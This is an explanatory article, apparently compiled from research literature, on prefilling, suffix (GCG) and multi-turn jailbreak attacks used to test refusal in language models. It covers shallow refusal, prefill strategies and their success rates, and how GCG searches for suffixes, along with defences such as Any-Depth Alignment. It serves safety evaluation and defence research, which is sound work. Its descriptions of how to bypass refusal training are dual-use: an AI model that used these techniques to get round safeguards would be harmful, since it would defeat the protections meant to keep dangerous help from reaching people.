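# Prefilling, suffix and multi-turn jailbreak attacks as tests of refusal, in distribution and out of distribution

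## How a language model refuses, and how an attack can interfere

A jailbreak attack is an input or intervention that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with, for example, weapons or fraud, and researchers use jailbreak attacks to test how well that training holds. They often use three types of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In a suffix attack, the attacker appends an optimised string to the request. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker leads up to the request over several exchanges. A defence that stops one type may not stop the others, so it matters whether success on one test predicts success on another.

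### Text as a sequence of predictions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer turns a string into a list of these numbers. In the standard formulation, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out, each number corresponds to a vector, and the list of vectors is the model's whole input.

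The model uses that input to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the text. Because the choice is usually random, the model can refuse a request on one run and respond differently to the same request on the next. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) counts repeated sampling under varied settings as a jailbreak method in its own right.

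The probability of a whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens. Write x for everything that comes before the answer, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the answer's tokens. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use this same product to write down what their suffix attack optimises. Each factor takes the earlier tokens of the answer as given, so one can cut the product anywhere. A useful place is just after the opening few words:

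P(answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)

Invented figures show why the cut matters. Suppose a harmful answer needs a compliant opening, and the model produces one in 1% of runs and then continues to harmful content in 60% of those. A harmful answer then appears in 0.6% of runs. Refusal training can keep that rate low by reducing either probability or both. But if somebody else supplies the opening, only the probability of continuing matters, and the rate is 60%. Refusal that depends mainly on the first few tokens of the answer is called shallow refusal (in the literature, "shallow safety alignment").

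### The chat template

After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, the model continues whatever text it receives. A chat template adds the structure that a conversation needs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the template as code that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens around each message and a label for its role. The system role holds the developer's instructions, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's answers.

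Suppose a user asks for step-by-step instructions for a dangerous procedure. The chat template puts the developer's instructions first, inside system markers, then the request, inside user markers, and last a marker that opens the assistant's turn, with nothing after it. The model generates text from there until it produces the marker that closes the turn. If the user replies, the sequence now contains the request, the first answer and the new message, and the model starts generating again from the end.

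Templates differ between model families. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) each have their own markers, and Gemma's template has no system role. In those experiments, Gemma therefore ran without a system prompt, while Llama and Qwen ran with one that told them to avoid harmful content. Differences like this make it harder to compare models on the same attack.

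Whatever markers are used, the model receives all text as one stream of tokens, and a token's number doesn't record who wrote it. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the markers are supposed to convey that user text is external and possibly hostile, while assistant text is the model's own output, to trust and continue. The model needs the second convention in normal use, because it could not finish a sentence if it ignored the first half. But the same convention means that words an attacker places in the assistant's turn act as if the model had produced them.

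The markers only loosely determine which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activations to recognise which role's markers surrounded a piece of text, then applied it to a conversation in which the model's reasoning passages sat inside user markers. For one open model, the classifier still gave those passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as with the correct markers, so the style of the text influenced the result more than the markers did.

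Refusal seems to depend partly on the chat template. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took the assistant header, the few tokens between the user's message and the start of the answer, and inserted it again in the middle of a harmful answer. Well-aligned models then tended to stop and refuse. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples, clearly better than when it used the state at the most recent word of the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, where the refusal always comes right after the header, so the header comes to carry the signal of harmfulness. This is plausible, but the classifier results show only where the signal can be read, not why it is there.

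### How developers train refusal

Refusal training comes after pretraining, and developers usually mix several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. For request R, the example might be a polite sentence declining to help, and training raises the probability of each token in that sentence given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators say which of two answers they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to score answers from these preferences. In the usual version, Lambert explains, the logistic function converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. The language model then generates answers, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but trains the language model directly on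 the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

These refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Some newer training no longer teaches models to choose between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with the older approach. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical information, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. The paper's alternative, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, grades the answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness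 score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious prompts.

The change slightly complicates testing for refusal, because a model with this training may respond to a borderline request with general, non-operational guidance, which is neither a refusal nor a successful jailbreak.

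### Attackers, access and judges

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusal. This describes an attacker who sends queries like any other user, but it does not quite fit someone who prefills answers on a downloaded model, which is why the definition at the start uses the broader phrase "input or intervention". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user.

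A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can see, control and spend. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities (or equivalent scores) of the possible tokens.
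- Black-box, text only: the attacker sends inputs and reads the answers.

NIST adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Customers of a hosted model can't see its internals, but the provider may let them adjust the randomness of sampling or even write the start of the answer. Anthropic offered the second option for its Claude models when Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker a lot of computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could beat in 24 hours offers no real computational security.

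A judge then decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge can be a person, a rule or, increasingly, another language model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. For several of their tests, Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, which takes less computation but measures something slightly different, since an answer can lack those phrases and still be useless to an attacker. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful. Ulurmak and Kurban list six things that a test must specify before anyone can interpret such a score, including the attacker's access, the judge, the number of attempts, and the exact model version and settings.

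### Three places to act

In the template containing request R, an attacker can act at the start of the answer, at the end of the request, or in the conversation before the request.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker leaves R unchanged and writes the first few words of a compliant reply just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. This sets the first factor in the product above to 1, so only the second still depends on the model. The attacker must be able to write in the assistant's turn. Anyone with downloaded weights can do this, but customers of a hosted model can do it only if the provider allows it. The attack needs no gradients, and its simplest version needs no search.

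Most chatbot users control only the text inside the user markers, and the attack by Zou and colleagues works within that restriction. It leaves R intact and appends a string that a search procedure has chosen to make an affirmative opening more likely. The attacker therefore tries to raise the first factor without writing any of the model's answer. The search needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily to the target, because strings optimised on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

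The third place an attacker can interfere is the earlier conversation. The attacker starts with messages that look harmless, lets the model answer them, and sends R, perhaps reworded, several turns later. By then x contains the model's own previous answers, marked as assistant text. NIST's example is Crescendo, which uses seemingly benign prompts and adapts them to the model's replies. Its developers later had a second language model write the prompts. The attacker needs only text access to the model. Because the whole context has changed, either factor may differ from its value when R is sent without the earlier conversation.

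There is some reason to expect prefilling and suffix results to be correlated, because both attacks work through the opening of the answer, and a model that could recover from a bad opening should resist both. There is less reason to expect multi-turn results to follow the same pattern, because the attacker may never need an unusual opening. These expectations are based only on the mechanism, and a suffix also changes the context for every later token.

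### The request sets

To measure any of this, researchers replace R with a list of actual harmful requests. Six such request sets come up repeatedly.

- AdvBench dates from Zou and colleagues' work in 2023. Many of its requests are close to duplicates: in a similarity analysis in *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, over 70% of them exceeded a similarity score of 0.9.
- HEx-PHI has 330 requests across 11 kinds of harmful use. It is the set on which Qi and colleagues counted refusal openings.
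- SORRY-Bench is a broad set of unsafe requests for testing refusal.
- HarmBench contains "standard behaviors", which stand alone, as well as requests that come with extra context or concern copyright. Many studies use only the standard ones.
- JailbreakBench has 100 requests in 10 categories, among them fraud, malware, harassment and privacy.
- ClearHarm has 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons.

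Anyone who trains on one dataset and tests on another has to check whether the two share requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses 128 training requests from AdvBench and two other datasets, with the data filtered so that no request appears in both training and testing.

Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) argue in *ClearHarm* that many requests in older sets are ambiguous, or have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. They show that deleting one word from a request in StrongREJECT, another common set, makes it acceptable to answer, though the answer is still useful for the original purpose. An attack that rephrases requests can therefore look stronger than it is. They limited ClearHarm to requests with only offensive uses, and report that attacks succeed less often on it than on StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer and SORRY-Bench.

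*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports a contrasting result. It tested PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another, and every attacking model succeeded more often on ClearHarm than on HarmBench. The two results don't strictly conflict, because HarmBench was not among the sets Hollinsworth and colleagues named, and the PAIR test covered only one attack and the first 50 ClearHarm requests. Still, a request set with more dangerous topics is not necessarily harder to attack.

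## Prefilling attacks and shallow refusal

In a prefilling attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer and the model generates only what follows. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe this as a small change to ordinary generation. With x again standing for everything before the answer, the software skips the first k draws and inserts a fixed sequence ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ instead. Sampling starts at position k + 1, from the model's distribution over possible next tokens:

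yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

From there on generation is normal. The attacker changes neither the request nor the model's parameters.

The product rule shows why such a small change can have a large effect. The probability of a whole answer can't exceed the probability of its first token, because every other factor in the product is at most 1. Suppose that every harmful answer to some request begins with a token from a small group C of compliant first words. Then

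P(harmful answer | x) ≤ P(y₁ is in C | x)

Training that lowers the right-hand side makes harmful answers rare, whatever happens to the later factors. As an invented example, suppose that before safety training the first token falls in C 80% of the time, and 90% of the answers that start this way are harmful. Then 72% of all answers are harmful. If training cuts the 80% to 0.1% and changes nothing else, only 0.09% of answers are harmful, and the model looks very safe on an ordinary test. But an attacker who supplies a first token from C still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

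Real training also changes the probabilities of later tokens, at least somewhat, and a single word rarely determines the rest of an answer. It is therefore an empirical question how much a real model's refusal depends on its opening words.

### The evidence for shallow refusal

Qi and colleagues made this diagnosis. They first took base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training, and prefilled their answers with an opening refusal. For the 330 HEx-PHI requests, the table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

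| Base model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

For comparison, the safety-trained versions of the two models scored 0% and 2.1% with no forced opening. Forcing a few opening words therefore made the base models look about as safe as the trained ones. Qi and colleagues find this unsurprising, because people who start to refuse in ordinary text usually go on refusing, and pretraining already teaches models that pattern.

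The result shows that a shortcut exists. Training could get a low harmfulness score just by making refusal openings likely. To find out whether training really takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far safety training had moved the model's predictions at each position in an answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P_trained(v) × log [P_trained(v) / P_base(v)]

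where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models receive the same request and the same earlier answer tokens. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the trained model favours tokens that the base model makes unlikely. For the answer text they used harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests, which they had obtained from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Well into a harmful answer, the trained model predicted nearly the same next words as the base model.

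They then used the same harmful answers as prefills of increasing length k. As k grew, the attack success rate (ASR) on the trained models rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

This curve mixes two effects, though, because a larger k both carries the model further past the point where it would normally refuse and gives it more harmful text to continue. Prefilling an affirmative phrase with no harmful content would separate these effects better.

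Fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further, gave similar results. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most. That fits the diagnosis, since an attacker who only has to undo a change to those tokens should need little training.

### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

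Refusal is shallow partly because the training data contain almost no examples of recovery, where an answer starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and Qi and colleagues point out that nobody naturally writes an answer like that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers that the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has harmful continuations to penalise.

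Even the refusals in the training data may teach a model little beyond their first words. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from a language model's tendency to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. A base model that has produced the start of a refusal already gives the rest a high probability, so training has little left to correct there.

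In imitation training, each step raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 0.02 and a word in the middle had a probability of 0.98, the push on the middle word is about a fiftieth as strong (0.02 against 0.98). Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that where the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token distribution at the start of training is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the token scores. They show that direct preference optimisation suppresses updates at late positions in the same way.

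Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but it levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well, and say the evidence supports only a soft version of the assumption. At p = 0.5, the learning signal is still half its maximum. The theory therefore explains why the signal weakens after the opening better than it explains why later tokens should hardly change.

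*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the imbalance to the structure of the training loss. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that handle early positions receive gradient from many loss terms, while a late token affects few terms besides its own. This would apply to any text a model trains on, so it can't by itself explain why refusal in particular should be shallow, whereas the argument from consistency at least depends on how predictable the rest of a refusal is.

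The consistency argument implies that if a model tends to continue whatever has just started, the position of the harmful text shouldn't matter much. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point inside a refusal and letting the model continue. The model could turn to harmful content even after a long refusal. This counts as a prefilling attack because the attacker still writes the start of the answer, although most of the prefill is a refusal. A model that resists harmful prefills of up to 100 tokens might still fail this test, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is only part of the problem.

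The effects of training don't have to be concentrated in the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request, then commit to a decision, and only then reply. The model diverged from a version without this training throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and less afterwards. This makes the decision an obvious target. When the researchers overwrote it, the reply could become either safer or less safe, although training had also made the reply itself somewhat harder to corrupt.

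### One opening or several

Prefilling attacks predate the diagnosis of shallow refusal. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) assumed only that the attacker can get a next-token prediction for any input, as anyone running an open-weight model (one with downloadable parameters) can. On 485 AdvBench requests, they compared a plain affirmative phrase with a longer opening that also began the answer itself and broke off mid-sentence. They expected the model to refuse less often when it was already partway through a compliant sentence.

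The longer opening worked much better than the plain phrase on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. One researcher labelled the answers by hand and found 0.4% harmful with no attack, 35.3% with the plain phrase and 90.9% with the longer opening. On Vicuna-7B, which has weaker refusal, the automated judge Llama Guard classified about 85% of answers as harmful with either opening.

The attack was also quick to prepare. A small helper model running in batches wrote the openings in about a second each, while optimisation methods could take one to two hours per request. Vega and colleagues noticed that some successful answers were vague or possibly wrong. Their score measures compliance, and they left the quality of the answers to later work.

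Small changes in wording can matter as much as length. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested three openings on each of 100 AdvBench requests. All three restated the request and differed only in simple formatting. At least one of the three worked on 22% of requests with Gemma-7B, 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 99% with Qwen3-8B.

The benefit of trying several openings differed across the three models. On Qwen, the standard opening worked 61% of the time and a trivially reformatted version worked 98% of the time, so nearly all of the gain came from finding the right format. On Llama, the best single opening worked on roughly three quarters of requests, and the others succeeded on some that it missed. On Gemma, trying more openings added almost nothing. The whole experiment took about 7 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with about 64 hours for optimising suffixes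 request by request.

Without an attack, each of these models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen refused most often but was the easiest to attack. In these tests, an evaluator could not have used a model's ordinary refusal rate to predict how it would respond to a prefill.

Gemma seems to resist prefilling attacks by recovering partway through its response. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that it often accepted the affirmative opening and then broke off to refuse, sometimes incoherently. Deeper refusal should produce this behaviour, but Gemma's may not go very deep. When Qi and colleagues used prefills that contained actual harmful text, attack success rates passed 50% on the models they tested, which included a 7B Gemma chat model.

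### FAR.AI's study of open-weight models

Most of these models are small, and several are old. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published a much larger test. It covered 50 open-weight models from six providers, the 179 requests in ClearHarm and 23 strategies for writing the opening. Each strategy had five versions, which gave 115 openings per request. An uncensored open model wrote most of them. None of the strategies was designed for a particular model.

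Two automated judges scored the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the answer as strong, practical help. Neither judge received the prefill, which is sensible because a judge given the attacker's words may count them against the model. As a control, the researchers sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

When the researchers pooled all the strategies, counting a request as a success if any opening worked, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Among the large recent models they examined most closely, the lowest pooled rate was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. For most of the others, the best single strategy also had a high success rate, at 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS.

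Pooled figures give the attacker a lot of attempts, so the control matters. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests within 115 ordinary attempts, so prefilling can account for only a small part of its pooled score. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next had the highest refusal rates without a prefill, and there the increase really does come from the attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which borrows the 23 strategies for its own tests, builds the control into the score. It subtracts the probability that the model complies with the plain request from the probability that it complies with the prefilled one:

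prefill attack rate = P(comply | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ) − P(comply | x)

Larger models were no safer. Within most model families the pooled success rate was about the same at every size, and in one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, it rose with size. Vega and colleagues had found that the larger Llama-2 model was safer. By Llama Guard's scoring, their longer opening succeeded 66% of the time on the 7B model and 51% on the 13B model, but this result covers only one pair of models and one type of opening. The newer comparison is also limited, because nearly every pooled score is close to 100%, which would hide a modest benefit from size.

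The success rate depended heavily on the opening. Averaged over six recent models, a generic affirmative opening succeeded on 19.6% of requests. Naming the topic of the request raised this to 47.1%, and the best strategy averaged 73.7%. Openings that scrambled or broke up the text did badly. An evaluator who tried only the generic opening could easily conclude that a model resists prefilling when another opening would succeed on most requests.

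#### Reasoning models

Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and an attacker can prefill either part. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically produced the harmful material in the reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks. That seems right for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can read the reasoning, and the harmful parts were usually well organised.

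By contrast, the 120B version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, usually identified the request as disallowed in its reasoning and then refused. Even with all strategies pooled, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer, pooled success rose to at least 99%. This also reduced the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, by between 10 and 54 percentage points for almost every strategy. That loss may not matter to an attacker who only wants factual information.

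Openings written for a particular model worked even better. One succeeded on 92.2% of requests for GPT-OSS, while scores on the mathematics problems fell by only 4.8 points. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening reached 54.8%, about 22 points above the best general strategy, and a variation on it reached 83.8%. The researchers report doing little prompt engineering to get these results. Some of the two models' resistance was therefore specific to the openings in the general test, although both still resisted the general strategies better than earlier models did.

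Even if a developer fixed prefilling completely, anyone with the model's parameters could still use other attacks. One is abliteration, which edits the parameters to remove refusal. The edited versions of Qwen3-Next Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3% of requests, roughly the same as the pooled prefilling results. When another language model compared the quality of the answers, it preferred the prefilled answers in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS, but strongly preferred the edited version's answers for both Qwen models.

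Struppek and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their study. Most of the requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so the results may not apply to specialised technical questions. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and the automated judges occasionally produced false positives and false negatives.

### Very long prefills

Most of these attacks prefill a phrase or a few sentences. Zhang and colleagues, whose assistant-header experiments are described in the previous section, used prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Aligned models rarely write harmful text that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request, then collected its answers to requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The answers averaged over 3,500 tokens, and a prefill of depth d was the first d tokens of one of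 them. The researchers let the target model write another 50 tokens after the prefill and searched those tokens for refusal phrases.

On AdvBench, prefilling 25 tokens of harmful text typically cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the request set. Harmful-opening training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start, raised that to between 47% and 61%.

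Zhang and colleagues' defence, Any-Depth Alignment, checks an answer as the model writes it. It has two versions. In the simpler one, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, inserts the assistant header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If the model refuses there, the software stops the answer. The other version skips the extra text and applies a linear classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted header. At 500 tokens on Gemma-2-9B, the simpler version produced refusals for 79% to 94% of requests, and the classifier version for at least 99.7%. The classifier version stayed near 100% on all the open models tested, up to the full 2,500 tokens. It flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

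These results suggest that a model retains the information needed for refusal long after it has stopped refusing. *J-Anchor* (2026) examined this more directly by tracking separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal during a prefill. Both signals weakened, but only the refusal signal had fallen to its level for harmless requests by the end of the prefill. The harmfulness signal was still above its own harmless level and remained detectable as the model continued. If this holds generally, a long prefill mainly disconnects refusal from the recognition of harm and weakens the recognition itself much less.

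Zhang and colleagues found that as the answer got longer, harmful and harmless conversations became harder to tell apart at the most recently generated word, which fits the fading signals in *J-Anchor* reasonably well. They also found that the conversations became easier to tell apart, which seems to conflict with *J-Anchor*, but they measured this at the inserted header tokens.

As Zhang and colleagues say, Any-Depth Alignment depends on someone trustworthy running the software, because a person who has downloaded the model can switch the checks off. It therefore suits hosted models best. But the operator of a hosted model can also refuse to accept prefills, so the defence is useful there mainly for stopping harmful answers that began some other way.

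### Prefilling as a test

Prefilling has some clear advantages over other attacks for an evaluator. It takes little more compute than running the model, and it always gets the chosen opening into the answer. A suffix attack can fail because the search for a good string went badly, in which case the low score reflects the search more than the model. Prefilling avoids this problem because it needs no search. The evaluator can also vary k and plot a curve that shows the k at which the model stops refusing.

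The disadvantage is that the score depends heavily on what the prefill contains. With the same GPT-OSS model, requests and judges, the figure was 25% when the attack went through the reasoning and 99% when it bypassed it. One prefilling test can therefore be a poor guide to another, even without considering suffixes or longer conversations. Interpreting a result requires knowing at least how long the prefill is, whether it contains harmful material or only agreement, where it goes in the output and how many versions the attacker tried.

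A model trained on prefills as a defence might learn to recognise particular phrases. To check for this, *INSEP* (2026), a defence against abliteration that also trains on prefills, uses 86 openings in training and different ones in the test. But the test openings come in only two simple formats, an affirmative phrase and a heading that restates the request, so the results may not hold for longer or more elaborate ones.

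The length of the prefill also changes the purpose of the test. An attacker with no special knowledge could write a short affirmative opening, so testing with one gives a rough idea of the risk from such a person. A 500-token prefill already contains much of a harmful answer, and someone who has that text needs the model less, so very long prefills are better treated as a test of whether a model can recover at all.

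### Models that reject prefilled answers

All of this works only if the attacker can write part of the model's answer. Vega and colleagues noted in 2023 that a service can protect itself by accepting text only for the user's part of the conversation. For a long time, Anthropic let customers write the start of Claude's answer, and recommended this for skipping introductions, getting output in a fixed format or keeping a role-play character consistent. It did not offer prefilling with extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

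According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards, and Claude Mythos Preview, no longer support a partial answer in the last assistant turn, and a request that includes one returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record the restriction for Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Earlier models still accept prefills, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which *Prompting best practices* still lists as a current model.

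The reason Anthropic gives in its guide is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. The guide does not give safety as the reason, but one of the old uses it lists is getting around unnecessary refusals, which means customers with harmless requests were relying on the same weakness as attackers.

The attack now always fails for anyone who can reach these models only through Anthropic's interface, because the request returns an error. Since the models give no answer to judge, we can't infer from this how deep their refusal goes. We can't infer it from the results for Claude Sonnet 4 either, because that model is older and later training may have changed the models' behaviour.

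The question still matters for the newer models, because there are other ways to get a compliant opening. An optimised suffix can make one more likely, and an attacker who samples many times may get one by chance. A prefilling test measures how likely the model is to continue from there. Customers can also still write earlier assistant messages, so an attacker can invent previous answers even without being able to start the current one, though this is closer to a multi-turn attack.

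A weakness in the model would not necessarily be a weakness in the product, because separate safety classifiers could stop an answer that the model would have continued, at least in the areas they cover. According to its release notes, Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers that check both requests and answers as they are generated. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes classifiers for cybersecurity and biology on that model. A prefilling test of the model alone would not measure the effect of these classifiers. Anthropic could still run such a test internally, but outside researchers who use the public interface can't, and have to rely on attacks that work through the user's messages.

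## Suffix attacks

A suffix attack appends a string to a harmful request. The string usually looks like nonsense, so people rarely write it by hand and use a program to search for it. Most of these programs are based on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

### How GCG searches

GCG does not look for a harmful answer directly. It looks for a suffix that makes one fixed opening likely, usually a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Write x for the request in its chat template, s for the suffix and y* for the opening. The search tries to minimise the loss

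L(s) = −log P(y* | x, s)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the opening, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely. A loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 0.1 to about 90%.

Zou and colleagues chose a target opening that restates the request, which keeps the model on topic. They also considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would be too strict, because it fixes one wording out of many and ties the suffix to a single request. The first word alone would be too loose, because a suffix could get an agreeable first word by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

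The search is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but can only swap one token for another. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and even a single swap offers 640,000 options. GCG uses gradients to narrow these down. Each step of the loop has three parts:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would help.
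2. It draws a batch of candidates from the most promising replacements. Each candidate differs from the current suffix by one token.
3. It runs the model on every candidate to get the true loss, and keeps the best one.

The third part is necessary because swapping a token is a large jump, and the gradient is only reliable for small changes.

In the original experiments, GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. Producing one 20-token suffix therefore took 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations. Each evaluation takes fairly little compute, since the model only calculates the probability of the opening and doesn't write an answer.

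Zou and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests and got harmful answers to 99% of them from Vicuna-7B and 56% from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also searched for universal suffixes, which work on many requests, by minimizing the total loss over 25 requests. The universal suffix for Llama-2 worked on 88% of those 25 requests and on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

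The optimised string can also go before the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) ran the same search with the string in that position and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 35% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with about 40% for ordinary suffixes.

### How suffixes differ from prefills

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model write the opening that a prefilling attacker would write directly. If the suffix had no other effect, the model would be equally likely to continue from that opening to a harmful answer in both attacks, so a suffix could never succeed more often than a prefill with the same opening.

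Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that many GCG suffixes change how a model continues its response as well as how it starts. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 741 requests. When the response was prefilled with an agreement, many of the suffixes led to more harmful answers than a row of filler characters in the same place.

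To find out how, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the later text. Blocking the path to the template tokens just before the answer made nearly all successful attacks fail. Even when they prefilled an affirmative opening, the same block stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. These template tokens include the assistant header, where Zhang and colleagues could detect whether a conversation was harmful. In the model's later layers, the suffix contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last of these tokens as other kinds of appended text did, and the request contributed very little. An effective suffix seems to partly displace the request's influence on the tokens where the model prepares its response.

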